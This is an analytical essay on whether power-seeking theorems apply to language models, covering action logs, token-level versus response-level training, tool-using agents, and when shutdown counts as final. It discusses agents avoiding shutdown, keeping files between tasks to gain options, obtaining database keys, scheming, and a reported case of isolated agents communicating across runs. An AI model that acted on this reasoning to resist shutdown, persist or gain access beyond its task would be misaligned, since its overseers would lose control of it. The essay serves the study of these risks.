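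Turner is right about the count as long as the customer's replies preserve the symmetry. The replies can break it even when the chatbot always has the same number of messages to choose from. Suppose that after message a the customer gives one of two replies with equal probability, while after message b the customer always gives the same reply. In each case the chatbot then picks one of two final messages, and each final text has an independent reward drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. POWER is 2/3 after either opening. But the value of a is the average of two maximums, while the value of b is a single maximum, and b is better with probability 19/36, or about 53%. So equal POWER and an equal number of options don't guarantee that two openings are equally likely to be better when someone else writes part of the text, though this example gives no reason to expect a chatbot to seek world domination.

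### A log that nobody reads

The example of the atom-by-atom planet left a more general disagreement unresolved. Turner's post, also published on his website as *MDPs are not subjective*, quotes an earlier objection from Ofer, who imagines a student who writes about every action in a blog that nobody reads. If we include the blog in the state, no two sequences of actions lead to the same state, so the graph becomes a tree.

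In the comments, Ofer turned this into an argument against Turner's position. If we add a log of the agent's actions to any environment, however complicated, and the log affects nothing else, then by Turner's reasoning most goals would no longer favour any particular action. Ofer found this unbelievable, because adding such a log can't remove a real incentive.

The earlier three-state machine, which can stay, move to the other room or switch off, shows what the log does. Let it run for three steps. We can add two kinds of log. One stops when the machine switches off. The other keeps recording which button the agent presses, even though the buttons no longer do anything. If all the rewards are different, the shares of reshufflings under average reward are as follows:

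| What a reward function can tell apart | Possible outcomes | Switching off at once is optimal | The best outcome has the machine off |
|---|---|---|---|
| final position only | 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| final position and a log that stops at shutdown | 15 | 1/15 | 7/15 |
| final position and a log that continues after shutdown | 27 | 1/3 | 19/27 |

The second row repeats the 15-response example, with "stay" and "move" as the letters and "off" as the end token. In the third row, each of the three buttons is the best first choice in a third of the reshufflings, so the theorem implies no tendency towards any of them. The machine even ends up off in about 70% of cases, because most sequences of three buttons include "off".

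Turner accepted that the log has this effect, and responded by separating the old goals from the new ones. Suppose most goals in the original process favour avoiding shutdown. We can carry each of them over to the logged process by giving every state the reward it had before, whatever the log contains. These goals still favour the same actions in the same proportions, as in the first row of the table. But they are a very unusual selection from the goals possible in the logged process, most of which depend on what is in the log.

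This answers the objection as Ofer put it. The log doesn't change the best policy for any goal that someone already had. An agent that wants the machine in room y will act the same way with or without the log. But the log does change the collection of goals that we count, because it lets an agent prefer one sequence of buttons to another even when the machine ends up in the same place.

Turner thought these extra goals explain why the tendency disappears. A reward function that depends on the log can reward any sequence of actions, and the same method works for any policy. Without a log, this is harder. He challenged Ofer to write a reward function for Pac-Man, based only on the game state, that makes it optimal to start by circling the level counterclockwise. Turner said such functions provably exist but seem difficult to specify.

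### Where the exchange stopped

Ofer thought a security camera in the robot's room could do the same job as the log, since its recording is part of the state. Turner replied that a camera stops recording the robot's choices once the robot is destroyed, so the usual reasons to avoid destruction still apply. A log that keeps recording choices after the robot's destruction is supernatural. In the table, a camera belongs in the second row and Ofer's log in the third.

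That was a good reply to the camera example, but Ofer had another. Suppose the robot is not destroyed but shut in a box from which it can't affect anything outside. If the box is a small enough part of the world, the robot is effectively dead, yet its movements inside still leave a record. He added that in any deterministic world whose physics can be run backwards, we could work out the full history of actions from the current state, except where two actions have identical effects. Any sufficiently detailed model of the world could then contain logs like his.

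This argument has a limit in the finite processes that the theorems cover. A finite number of states can't record infinitely many different histories, so eventually two histories must lead to the same state. But a finite process can still keep a complete record for longer than the modeller needs, and the theorems include no rule for when to ignore that record.

They also disagreed about which goals to count. Ofer wanted to weight each reward function by how likely we are to meet an AI system that pursues it, which he thought should favor functions with short descriptions. He expected few functions that depend on the log to have short descriptions, so a log that makes up a tiny part of the world shouldn't affect most of the goals that matter. Turner was willing to include a preference for simplicity in POWER, but he didn't find it obvious that this would restore the incentive, since many simple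 reward functions use the log. Neither proved his claim, and the length of a description depends on the language it is written in.

In practice they expected much the same thing. Turner wrote that the goals people want to give agents are highly structured, so we should still expect to see instrumental convergence in real systems. His case for expecting power-seeking in a process with a log therefore rests on the structure of those goals, which can't be derived from the shape of the graph.

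Turner's resolution is harder to apply to a language model. We can delete the machine's log and still have a position to reward. In the token-level process, the state after a given prompt consists entirely of the log, so a reward function that ignored it would treat every response the same. We have to choose some feature of the text to base the rewards on, such as whether the final answer is correct.

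That choice can create a preference about content where there was none. Reward functions over the 15 responses might depend only on whether a response contains the letter a. Starting with b is then optimal under every such function, because the model can still add an a later or leave it out. Starting with a is optimal only if responses containing a have at least as high a reward as those without it, because the model can't remove the letter. If reward functions instead depend only on whether a response contains b, then a is the first letter that is always optimal.

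## Whole responses and whole episodes as the unit

A trainer who scores only finished responses can equally treat each response as a single action. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CPGD*, define this version alongside the token-level one. The state is the prompt, the action is the full response, and the episode ends after one step. They omit the transition rule because nothing follows the response. They derive their training method at the response level but implement it with a separate term for each token, so the same program can fit both descriptions.

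Researchers call a problem like this a contextual bandit, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler pulls one arm and collects the payout, and the choice has no effect on what comes next. "Contextual" means the gambler sees some information before choosing, here the prompt. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) describes an MDP as a sequence of contextual bandits in which the context depends on earlier states and actions. The problem is therefore a plain contextual bandit only if a response doesn't affect what the model sees next.

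### Fifteen responses as fifteen actions

The toy model in the previous section had 15 possible responses. If each has an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, each is the best choice with probability 1/15. POWER is 15/16 before the model responds and 1/2 afterwards, whichever response it gives. No response leaves more options open than any other, so "power-seeking" does not refer to anything here. Corollary 6.14 still holds, but it implies only that a given response, whatever its content, is best no more often than the other 14 combined.

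At the token level, the probability that continuing was better than stopping at once was 14/15, because one of the 15 responses starts with the end token and the other 14 start with a letter. If the model wrote two tokens at a time, three responses (the empty one, a and b) would be complete after the first action, and the probability would be 12/15. If it wrote the whole response as a single action, there would be no decision about whether to continue. The responses and their rewards are the same in all three cases.

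### The argument that the token-level process is a bandit

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that the usual token-level process is really a contextual bandit. They examine the setup behind DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, in which a verifier gives a response 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. They identify two structural assumptions:

- The state is the sequence of tokens so far, so every state contains the full history of actions.
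- Reward arrives only at the end, and the training algorithm splits the credit for it evenly across the tokens.

If a whole response is the unit, the problem can be treated as a contextual bandit in which the prompt is the context and the verifier's score is the reward. The model builds the response token by token but receives no outside information along the way, so the complete response amounts to one arm.

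The even split comes from the algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses and computes an advantage for each one, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. Samineni and colleagues drop the penalty for drifting from the original model and assume that GRPO's limit on large updates isn't active. They can then move the advantage outside the sum over a response's tokens, because it is the same for each one. The resulting objective makes the tokens of correct responses more likely and the tokens of incorrect ones less likely.

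The paper calls this filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning. The trainer samples groups of responses from the current model, marks each response right or wrong, discards any group in which all the responses got the same mark, trains on the rest and repeats. The paper's version gives right and wrong responses equal weight, while GRPO's weights depend on how often the model succeeds.

To test the equivalence, they trained models both ways on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

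| Model | Test | GRPO | Filtered fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | GSM8K | 55.87 | 55.72 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Countdown | 37.73 | 37.86 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 78.24 | 76.37 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Countdown | 71.43 | 65.89 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | GSM8K | 82.4 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 92.1 | 91.5 |

GRPO and filtered fine-tuning perform similarly on GSM8K, but "comparable" slightly overstates their similarity elsewhere. On Countdown, GRPO is 5.5 points ahead for the larger model. Llama-3.2-3B, trained on GSM8K and tested on the harder MATH-500, scored 34.0 with GRPO and 49.4 with filtered fine-tuning.

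Similar scores also can't show that two methods treat the problem the same way. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) usually trains a second network to estimate the value of each partial response, so different tokens can get different credit. It scored 81.9 and 91.8 on GSM8K with the two largest models, about the same as the other methods.

The power-seeking theorems depend on their assumption about states. Any process with a known starting point and no randomness can be rewritten as one choice among complete plans. Spreading credit evenly across a response is part of the training algorithm. It affects what the model learns from each response, but it doesn't change which responses have the highest reward.

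The three-state machine from earlier sections also has no randomness, as a defender of the token-level framing could point out. It could choose all its button presses in advance, and the claim that "most reward functions favour staying on" also depends on grouping two outcomes, room x and room y, against one. The difference is that people may care whether the machine is on or off, whatever the plan was. Nothing happens outside the model between two tokens of a response, and the reader gets the same text whether the model chose it all at once or one token at a time.

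### Do individual tokens deserve credit?

Other researchers think giving every token equal credit loses useful information. *OPPO* (2026) defines the value of a partial response as the reward the current model can expect if it continues from there. A token's ideal credit is the change it makes to that value. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem, writes an equation that raises the chance to 90%, and then finishes correctly. The equation gets 40 percentage points of credit, and the rest of the response gets 10. *TPPO* (2026) also uses changes in value from one state to the next to distinguish between tokens.

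Even GRPO may learn about individual tokens. In *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of each token before and after a GRPO update. For nearly half of the tokens, the probability moved in the opposite direction to what the response's advantage would suggest. They propose that when a token appears in both successful and failed responses, the opposing updates cancel, while tokens more specific to successful responses keep their boost. When they estimated token values by sampling continuations, the boosted tokens had higher values than the suppressed ones in both successful and failed responses.

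He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, give a mathematical reason why response-level scores can be enough. They assume that each token has an unknown true reward and that a response's score is the discounted sum of those rewards. Under this assumption, they prove that the scores alone give an unbiased estimate of the update that the true token rewards would have produced.

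In *SPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead treat a whole chain of reasoning as one action. They found that PPO's value network distinguished correct from incorrect reasoning only near the end of a response. Across five maths benchmarks, their method averaged 58.1% with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 57.4% for GRPO and 56.4% for PPO.

Training practice doesn't settle whether the unit is a token or a whole response. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) associates the token-level view with learned value functions and the response-level (bandit) view with methods like GRPO, and notes that implementations mix the two. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) rewrites the response-level training objective as an equivalent token-level one.

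Showing that tokens deserve separate credit wouldn't restore a preference for open options either. In this research, the value of a partial response depends on how the current model would continue it, while POWER and the theorems use the best possible continuation. If the reward is pass or fail and there is enough room left, almost any partial response can still be continued to a correct answer, because the model could correct an earlier mistake. Almost every partial response therefore has an optimal value of 1, and a token that matters a great deal in training may make no difference to an optimal policy.

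### Why responses get longer

DeepSeek-R1's responses grew longer during training, and its developers connected this with the model learning to reflect on and check its work. Someone might instead suggest, based on the token-level count, that the model keeps writing because most reward functions favour continuing, but Samineni and colleagues offer a simpler explanation.

GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length. If a wrong response has an advantage of −1, each token gets a push of −0.01 when the response is 100 tokens long, but only −0.001 when it is 1,000 tokens long. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. For correct answers, the same division favours short responses. Samineni and colleagues attribute this bias to giving every token in a response equal credit and also scaling by length. The bias depends on the scaling, because without it each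 token would get the same push however long the response was.

They tracked this while training Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown. Under GRPO, correct responses became slightly longer. Incorrect responses shortened at first and then grew substantially, even as they became less common. When the model was trained only on correct responses, length stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that training on wrong answers contributed to the growth in their experiment. The experiment covered only one small model and one kind of puzzle, so it doesn't establish how much of the growth in DeepSeek-R1's responses has the same cause.

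Length growth of this kind doesn't confirm the theorem, which concerns responses that are optimal for some reward function. Here the growth was mostly in responses that received no reward. An optimal policy would also have no use for long reasoning when only the final answer counts, because it could write the answer immediately. Yang and colleagues note that extra tokens give a model room to reason and correct itself on complex tasks, but this helps because a real model, unlike an optimal policy, can't always find the answer immediately.

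Training can also make responses shorter. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, two simpler training methods led the model to produce trivial outputs, such as the marker that opens its reasoning and nothing else, because those outputs exploited the reward for correct formatting. Yang and colleagues describe ThinkPrune, which gives zero reward to any response over a length limit and lowers the limit during training.

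### When the environment answers

The bandit description stops working when something outside the model responds between its actions. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes single-response training as a degenerate MDP with one step. Agents act over many steps in a changing environment that they only partly observe. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which the model receives a goal and an observation, writes reasoning and then an action, and the environment carries out the action and returns a new observation. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) uses tokens as the unit for a single response and turns as the unit for agents.

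A model can gain by waiting to choose until it has received outside input. Suppose a customer replies yes or no with equal probability, and the model then sends one of two closing messages. Each of the four possible transcripts has an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The expected reward under the best policy is 2/3 if the model reads the reply before choosing its closing message, and 37/60, or about 0.62, if it has to choose in advance.

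We could still treat each complete rule, such as "send the first message after a yes and the second after a no", as an arm. But different rules share transcripts, so their rewards aren't independent. Shuffling rewards among rules is therefore different from shuffling them among transcripts, a distinction that didn't matter when each response had its own outcome.

When the unit is a whole episode, replies can also differ in how many outcomes remain possible after them. Suppose that asking the customer a question makes three settlements possible, while an insult makes the customer hang up, which leaves one outcome. If the model can choose among the settlements and all four outcomes have independent uniform rewards, asking the question is optimal with probability 3/4. Counting outcomes can therefore favour one kind of content over another, which it couldn't do when the unit was a single response.

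An unpredictable reply isn't enough; the model also needs some control over what follows. Suppose it can end the conversation now or send a message after which chance alone decides between two outcomes. If the rewards 1, 1 and 0 are assigned to the three outcomes, ending now is better in two of the three possible arrangements, just as staying off was for the earlier agent whose only alternative was a two-state loop. This doesn't contradict Corollary 6.14, which compares outcomes the agent can be sure of reaching.

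### What ends an episode

In most reinforcement learning, the environment ends the episode when the agent succeeds, fails or runs out of steps. Yang and colleagues point out that in language model training the model usually ends it by producing the end-of-sequence token. The length of an episode therefore depends partly on the model's policy. In a longer task, the episode might instead end when a user leaves or a program reaches its turn limit.

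Training software also has to assign a reward to being finished. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* sends every finished response to an absorbing state with no reward. If the reward for being finished is always 0, the proofs can't swap it with the other rewards, and the sign of those rewards can determine whether stopping is best. However many options are open, stopping early never helps if each extra turn has a reward between 0 and 1, and stopping at once is best if each has a reward between -1 and 0.

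The episode people have in mind may also differ from the one that matters in training. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes the intuitive episode from the incentivised episode, which is the stretch of time over which training pressures a model to optimise. He argues that debates about whether a model has goals beyond the episode will be difficult until we know how long the incentivised episode is. He is also concerned that a model might naturally develop longer-term goals that training didn't incentivise.

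Files, stored memories and sent messages can all remain after an episode ends. Suppose a model does two tasks in a row, and one of its two possible responses to the first task also saves a file. With the file, the model can choose among three results in the second task. Without it, only one result is possible. Each response and each result has an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Whether saving the file tends to be better depends on whether the file survives and on which rewards the goal includes:

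| Is the file still there for the second task? | Rewards that count | Saving the file is better in |
|---|---|---|
| no | first task only | 50% of draws |
| no | both tasks | 50% of draws |
| yes | first task only | 50% of draws |
| yes | both tasks | 67.5% of draws |

Deleting the file between tasks removes the preference, and so does a goal that covers only the first task. A developer can control the deletion, at least in principle. Ending the training episode after the first task is less reliable, because it limits what training rewards but doesn't guarantee that the model's goals stop there.

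METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another across runs. When that happens, one agent's actions can change what another observes, so an MDP that covers a single run leaves out part of the environment.

The theorems are therefore vacuous when an episode is one response and nothing the response affects comes back to the model. They can be informative about a conversation or multi-turn task if some replies leave the model more outcomes to choose from than others. For a series of separate tasks, they require both a lasting effect, such as the saved file, and a goal that counts the later tasks.

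## Agents with tools and a state outside the text

Unlike the text-only processes, a language model with tools can change an environment outside its text. A coding agent can delete a file, for example, and then be unable to produce some results, whatever it writes afterwards. The power-seeking theorems compare actions by the outcomes they leave reachable, so there is more for them to apply to here than there was for single responses. But the theorems assume that the agent sees the full state, and most of the environment never appears in the model's input.

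### One turn of the loop

A model does nothing between calls. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Lightning*, a framework for training agents, describe each call as a stateless mapping from a prompt to a response. If an agent seems to remember something, that is because the scaffold put it back into the next prompt. One turn usually goes like this:

1. The scaffold assembles the context from its instructions, the task and a record of what has happened so far.
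2. The model writes some text, which may include a tool call, such as a search query or a command to run.
3. The scaffold finds the call, checks whether it is allowed and runs it.
4. The tool returns a result. It may also change something outside the text, such as a file or a database.
5. The scaffold adds the result to the record.
6. If the record has grown too long, the scaffold shortens it.

The loop then starts again, until the model gives a final answer or something else stops it.

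Luo and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that answers questions from documents. Its state has four main variables: the user's question, a search query, the retrieved passages and the answer. The model writes the query from the question alone, and the search tool receives only the query. The model then writes the answer from the question and the passages.

There are several ways to carry out the last step. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) compares two. Observation masking hides old tool results but keeps everything the agent wrote and did, while summarisation replaces old turns with a short text. In *ReSum* (2025), the model restarts with only the original question and the summary. *CompactionRL* (2026) also keeps a short part of the most recent interaction verbatim.

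### A partially observed process

Researchers usually write this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent receives observations instead of seeing the state itself. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives a full definition, with these parts:

- a set of states S, a set of actions A and a set of observations O
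- a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), as in any MDP
- an emission rule E(o | s), which gives the probability of each observation in each state
- a reward function, a distribution over starting states and a discount rate.

At turn t the environment is in state sₜ and the agent receives the observation oₜ. The policy then chooses an action based on the history so far:

hₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

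For a coding agent, the hidden state includes every file on the machine, even those the agent has never opened. It also includes the current permissions, the running programs (including the agent's own) and the people involved, such as a colleague editing the same file. An observation might be a list of file names or an error message.

Published definitions differ on where the memory is kept. In the definition above, an observation is whatever has just arrived, and the agent keeps the history. Luo and colleagues instead define the state as a snapshot of the running program, an observation as the whole input to one model call, and an action as the whole output. The memory is then part of the state, and the scaffold determines how much of it the model sees. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) defines the policy on the full history but adds that the agent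 can access only a bounded window of it.

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* divides an agent's actions into text, which doesn't directly alter the external state, and structured actions, which query a tool or change that state. This division works only if we leave people out of the external state. A message that persuades an administrator to grant access changes the agent's permissions, as a command might.

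To apply the theorems, we have to turn the POMDP into a process whose state the agent can see. The simplest way is to assume the agent sees the full state, but this gives it information it may not have. Suppose an agent can either submit its work, which leads to one final result, or try a password. It has two candidate passwords and one attempt. The right password opens a database, where the agent can choose among four other final results. The wrong one locks the account, which is the sixth. The reward for each result is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

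If the agent knows which password is right, it can reach any of the five results that follow an attempt, so submitting without an attempt is optimal with probability 1/6. If it has to guess, it gets the best of the four database results half the time and the lockout the other half, so the probability rises to 0.35. If the agent can first read a file that contains the right password, the probability returns to 1/6, even though reading the file changes nothing in the outside world.

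The swap argument behind the theorems still works for an agent with incomplete knowledge, because it compares two sets of visit distributions and doesn't depend on why some distributions are missing from a set. But the symmetry has to hold between the futures that the agent can bring about given what it knows, which is harder to check than a symmetry in a diagram of states.

The textbook alternative replaces the hidden state with a belief, meaning the probability of each hidden state given the history. Beliefs form an MDP, and *Belief-State Engine* (2026) cites the classical result that some optimal policy depends on the history only through the belief. One difficulty for the theorems is that shuffling rewards freely among beliefs produces goals about what the agent believes, such as being unsure whether the tests pass. Goals about the world are more restricted, because the reward for a belief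 has to be an average over the world states it covers.

The second difficulty is that a language model is generally not a policy in this process. A policy must respond the same way whenever the state is the same, but *Belief-State Engine* argues that a model also responds to irrelevant differences in the history, so two histories that support the same belief can lead to different output probabilities. The model also couldn't calculate the belief exactly because, as *PABU* (2026) notes, an agent has no direct access to the hidden states or the rules by which they change.

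We could instead treat the whole history as the state. This avoids both difficulties, but the states again form a tree, as in the token-level process. Once the scaffold shortens the history it gives the model, the state also no longer matches what the model sees.

### What a summary leaves out

Suppose a coding agent tidies up a project, deleting the backup in one run and keeping it in another. Both runs produce the same summary, "Clean-up finished, tests pass." If the agent then tries to restore the backup, it fails in the first run and succeeds in the second, even though its context and action are identical. If we treat the context as the state, the process is not Markov, because what happens next also depends on what the agent did before the summary.

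Averaging over the two runs doesn't solve the problem. If the agent deleted the backup in 30% of the runs that produced this summary, restoring it works 70% of the time. An agent with a different goal might have deleted it in 90% of such runs, so restoring it would work only 10% of the time. The theorems assume that the transition rule stays fixed as the reward function varies, but here the apparent transition rule depends on the agent's earlier behaviour, and therefore on its goal.

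*Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point more generally. A belief based on a summary is a mixture of the beliefs associated with every history that could have produced that summary. If those histories call for different decisions, the agent can't tell which one to make. The paper doesn't claim that a summary is a sufficient statistic, meaning one that keeps everything in the history relevant to the present state. *Beyond Memory* (2026) similarly describes shortened contexts as transformed records of past evidence rather than consistent estimates of the current world.

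Summarising can break the Markov property but doesn't have to. In this example, a summary that mentioned the deleted backup would avoid the problem. *CompactionRL* changed only the model that wrote an agent's summaries, and reports that the agent's success depends on their quality. Masking would keep the delete command in view but might hide the error message showing that the command had failed.

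If the state includes both the context and the outside world, as Luo and colleagues' snapshot can, the Markov property is restored because the next state depends only on the current state and the action. But the agent observes only the context, so this is again a POMDP, and the agent's memory is limited to what the scaffold returns to it.

### Who is acting

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a language model can be part of the agent or part of the environment. It shows a setup where models choose the actions, produce the next state and assign the rewards, each with its own prompt. Even in an ordinary agent, when the context has to be shortened, it is unclear whether the component that shortens it belongs to the agent or the environment.

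In *ReSum*, a separate tool writes the summary when the scaffold calls it, so summarising is naturally modelled as part of the environment. *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) describes MemAct, in which the agent calls a tool that condenses selected messages and removes the originals. The agent's action set therefore includes choosing what to discard. *CompactionRL* falls between the two because the length of the record triggers the summary, but the model being trained writes it. Training reinforces good summaries along with other good outputs.

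The set of actions also depends on how much of the system we include:

- If the agent is the model, an action is one output. The model can ask to delete a file, but the scaffold may refuse.
- If the agent is the model and its scaffold, the refusal is part of the agent's own decision-making. Its actions are the commands that actually run, together with steps the model never requested, such as retrying a failed command.
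- If the agent is a group of instances, an action is one command from each of them. Three instances with ten possible commands each have 1,000 joint actions. Each instance still sees only its own context, so the group can't coordinate freely unless its members exchange messages.

The number of agents needn't match the number of models either. Luo and colleagues explain that one model can act as two agents if the scaffold gives it different instructions, for example to search in the first call and to answer in the second. They say that giving each model in a multi-model system its own decision process is straightforward but ignores how the models depend on one another.

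This dependence is a particular problem for the power-seeking theorems. Suppose two instances of a model work on the same project, and we treat the second as part of the first one's environment. The theorems describe what the first would do under every reshuffling of its rewards while the second's behaviour stays fixed. But both instances run on the same weights, so if training had given the first a different goal, it would probably have given the second a different goal too, and the environment would have changed along with the reward function. We can count the two as one agent, or assume that the second one's behaviour is fixed, but that assumption needs a reason. The same problem arises if the acting model writes summaries that we treat as part of the environment.

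### One task in three encodings

Even with the boundary settled, the result depends on what the state records. Suppose an agent has written some code and has three possible moves. Submitting the code leads to one final state. Editing it further lets the agent choose between two others, and obtaining a database key lets it choose among another four. All seven final states are permanent, and the agent maximises average reward.

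If all the rewards are different, each of the seven final states is equally likely to be the best. Submitting is therefore optimal in 1/7 of the reshufflings, editing in 2/7 and obtaining the key in 4/7. Theorem 6.13 gives the same ranking, because the four final states reachable by obtaining the key contain a copy of the two reachable by editing, and those two contain a copy of the one reachable by submitting.

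Suppose the state also logs what the agent writes after its first move. The agent always writes two symbols, each 0 or 1, so there are four possible strings. After it obtains the key, each string leads to a different world state. After it chooses to edit, only the first symbol affects the world state, and after it submits, neither does. But because the state includes the log, each move can still lead to four distinct endings, so each move is optimal in a third of the reshufflings.

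A third encoding removes the log but lets the agent attach one of 20 closing messages when it submits. If the reward can depend on which message the agent attaches, 20 of the 26 possible endings follow submission.

| What the state records | Endings after submit, edit, key | Submit is optimal | Edit is optimal | Key is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the final world state | 1, 2, 4 | 1/7 | 2/7 | 4/7 |
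| the world state and a log of symbols | 4, 4, 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| the world state and any closing message | 20, 2, 4 | 20/26 | 2/26 | 4/26 |

So the theorem can favour taking the key, no action or submitting, depending on the encoding, although the key opens the same database in all three. Goals that depend only on the seven world states give 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 in every encoding. Turner made the same point about action logs. It is easier to apply to an agent with tools than to a text-only model, because the agent's world still has states when we ignore the text.

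It is less convincing for the closing messages. One message might admit a bug and another might hide it, which could change what the user believes and does. Since the user is part of the hidden state, the messages may produce as many as 20 world states. Whether those differences count again depends on the reward domain.

### What counts as shutdown

If states are the model's inputs, being off can't be a state. In a POMDP, however, the hidden state can include whether the agent's process is running. At least four events could count as shutdown, and whether each is final depends on what we identify as the agent.

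| Event | Agent is a single response | Agent is one run of a model and scaffold | Agent is all instances of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-sequence token | final | routine, unless the scaffold accepts the output as the final answer | routine |
| Context is full | final | final, unless the scaffold can shorten the context | routine |
| Someone kills the process | final if it interrupts the response | final, unless something restarts the run | loss of one instance |
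| Developer withdraws the model | final if it interrupts the response | final, unless the scaffold switches to another model | final, unless the developer brings it back |

Whether a full context ends a run depends on how the agent's context is managed. In the comparison runs in *ACM* (2026) that have no context management, the agent stops only when it gives a final answer or reaches a limit of 128,000 tokens. With summaries, the run continues after the agent reaches the limit. *ECHO* (2026) found that summarising lets agents run for longer, though they also take more turns and write longer responses.

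Killing a process may not end the task either. Luo and colleagues' software detects crashes and hung tool calls, and can retry a failed task or give it to another instance. If one instance can achieve everything another could, the group can still reach the same final results after losing the second. If the group's goals concern only those results, the theorems then give no reason to expect it to protect that instance.

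A run can continue after its original model is withdrawn. A scaffold normally reaches a model through a web address, and a different model could be served at the same address and use the same files and instructions. The original agent has then ended if we identify it with the original model's weights, but not if we identify it with the scaffold and its stored data.

Corollary 6.14 concerns a state in which the agent can stay forever. A killed agent can no longer act, but people may go on changing its files, so the world doesn't stay in one state. Even if everything stops changing, there may be many states in which the agent has been killed, because it could have left different work behind.

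The coding example has seven final world states, and we can add an eighth in which the agent leaves everything as it found it. If the agent can end up in any of these with its process either running or killed, there are 16 permanent states. Accepting an immediate kill leads to only one of them, so it is optimal in 1/16 of the reshufflings. But in half of the reshufflings, the best state is one where the process is killed, because the agent can finish its work first. If we instead merge all the killed states into one, ending up killed is optimal in only 1/9 of the reshufflings.

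With 16 separate states, most reward functions favour avoiding an early interruption, but they do not tend to favour staying on once the work is done. The claim that the agent would resist shutdown at any time can hold only in the merged version, or if the agent's goals give it something further to do.

### Measuring an agent's influence

These counts describe what an agent could do. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses records of agents' behaviour to estimate how much influence they actually have. Its measure is empowerment, the mutual information between an agent's actions and later states. Roughly, this is how much knowing an action improves our prediction of what happens afterwards, compared with knowing only the current state.

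The original definition takes the highest value obtainable from any way of choosing actions. Song and colleagues use the agent's actual policy π instead, and call the result effective empowerment:

𝓔(π) = E[I(aₜ; s* | sₜ)]

Here I is mutual information in bits, aₜ is the agent's action in state sₜ, and s* is the state a random number of steps later, with smaller numbers more likely. E averages over the states the agent visits. If the agent in the coding example has obtained the key, its choice carries 2 bits of information about the result when it chooses each of the four final states equally often, and none when it always chooses the same one.

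The EELMA method turns the text of observations and actions into lists of numbers and trains neural networks to distinguish an agent's real future from futures taken from other runs. It then compares how well the networks do this with and without knowing the agent's action. In two text games where the researchers could calculate the true values, the estimates ranked states in a similar order, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94.

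EELMA also has to identify when two descriptions refer to the same state. Song and colleagues tested this by rewording the observations in one of the games, in which the agent moves around a small grid. Simple counting treated each new wording as a new state, and its typical error was 0.302 bits, compared with 0.048 for EELMA. EELMA therefore uses a learned measure of similarity to determine which descriptions count as the same state, a choice that the theorems leave to the modeller. This measure worked well in the games, but it doesn't show which differences between states a goal would depend on.

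On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, agents with higher empowerment tended to earn more reward. The rank correlation was between 0.83 and 0.94 for three of the four kinds of website, but the relationship was flat on the shopping site. Across all websites and models, the rank correlation was only 0.39.

The experiment closest to power-seeking used a modified version of WebArena's shop administration site. The agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in before it could start its task. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember one previous step, but failed in all 20 runs without memory. The smaller GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182 of its runs.

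Typing valid login details had higher estimated empowerment than typing invalid ones. The averages were 0.268 and −0.094 bits when Song and colleagues first averaged within each run, and 0.365 and −0.127 bits when they weighted every action equally. Mutual information can't be negative, and they attribute the negative values to their approximation, so the difference is more informative than the exact figures. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, which had only 22 invalid entries.

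This is evidence that the method can detect when an agent gains access to more of a system, but not that most goals favour gaining access, since every task required the agent to log in. Testing the second claim would require tasks with different goals, including some that don't need the password.

Empowerment also has a weakness that resembles the problem with the 20 closing messages. On customer-service tasks for a retailer, where the models passed only 3–7% of the time, smaller models had higher empowerment than larger ones. The smaller models made up invalid tool calls, which produced many different error messages, and the method counted these as influence. On WebArena's copy of Reddit, the Qwen model had high empowerment despite performing poorly, because in 40% of its runs it left the test site for external websites. Leaving gave it real influence over what it saw next but didn't help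 with the task.

Empowerment involves no reward function and depends on what the agent does, whereas POWER averages optimal values over many reward functions. In the coding example, if rewards are independent and uniform, POWER after obtaining the key is 4/5 whatever the agent's habits, but effective empowerment at the same point can be anything from 0 to 2 bits. An agent that always typed the right password at a login page would have no effective empowerment there, because its action would never vary. Low effective empowerment therefore doesn't show that an agent lacks options or wouldn't use them. Turner and colleagues also argue that POWER gives intuitive answers in some cases where empowerment doesn't.

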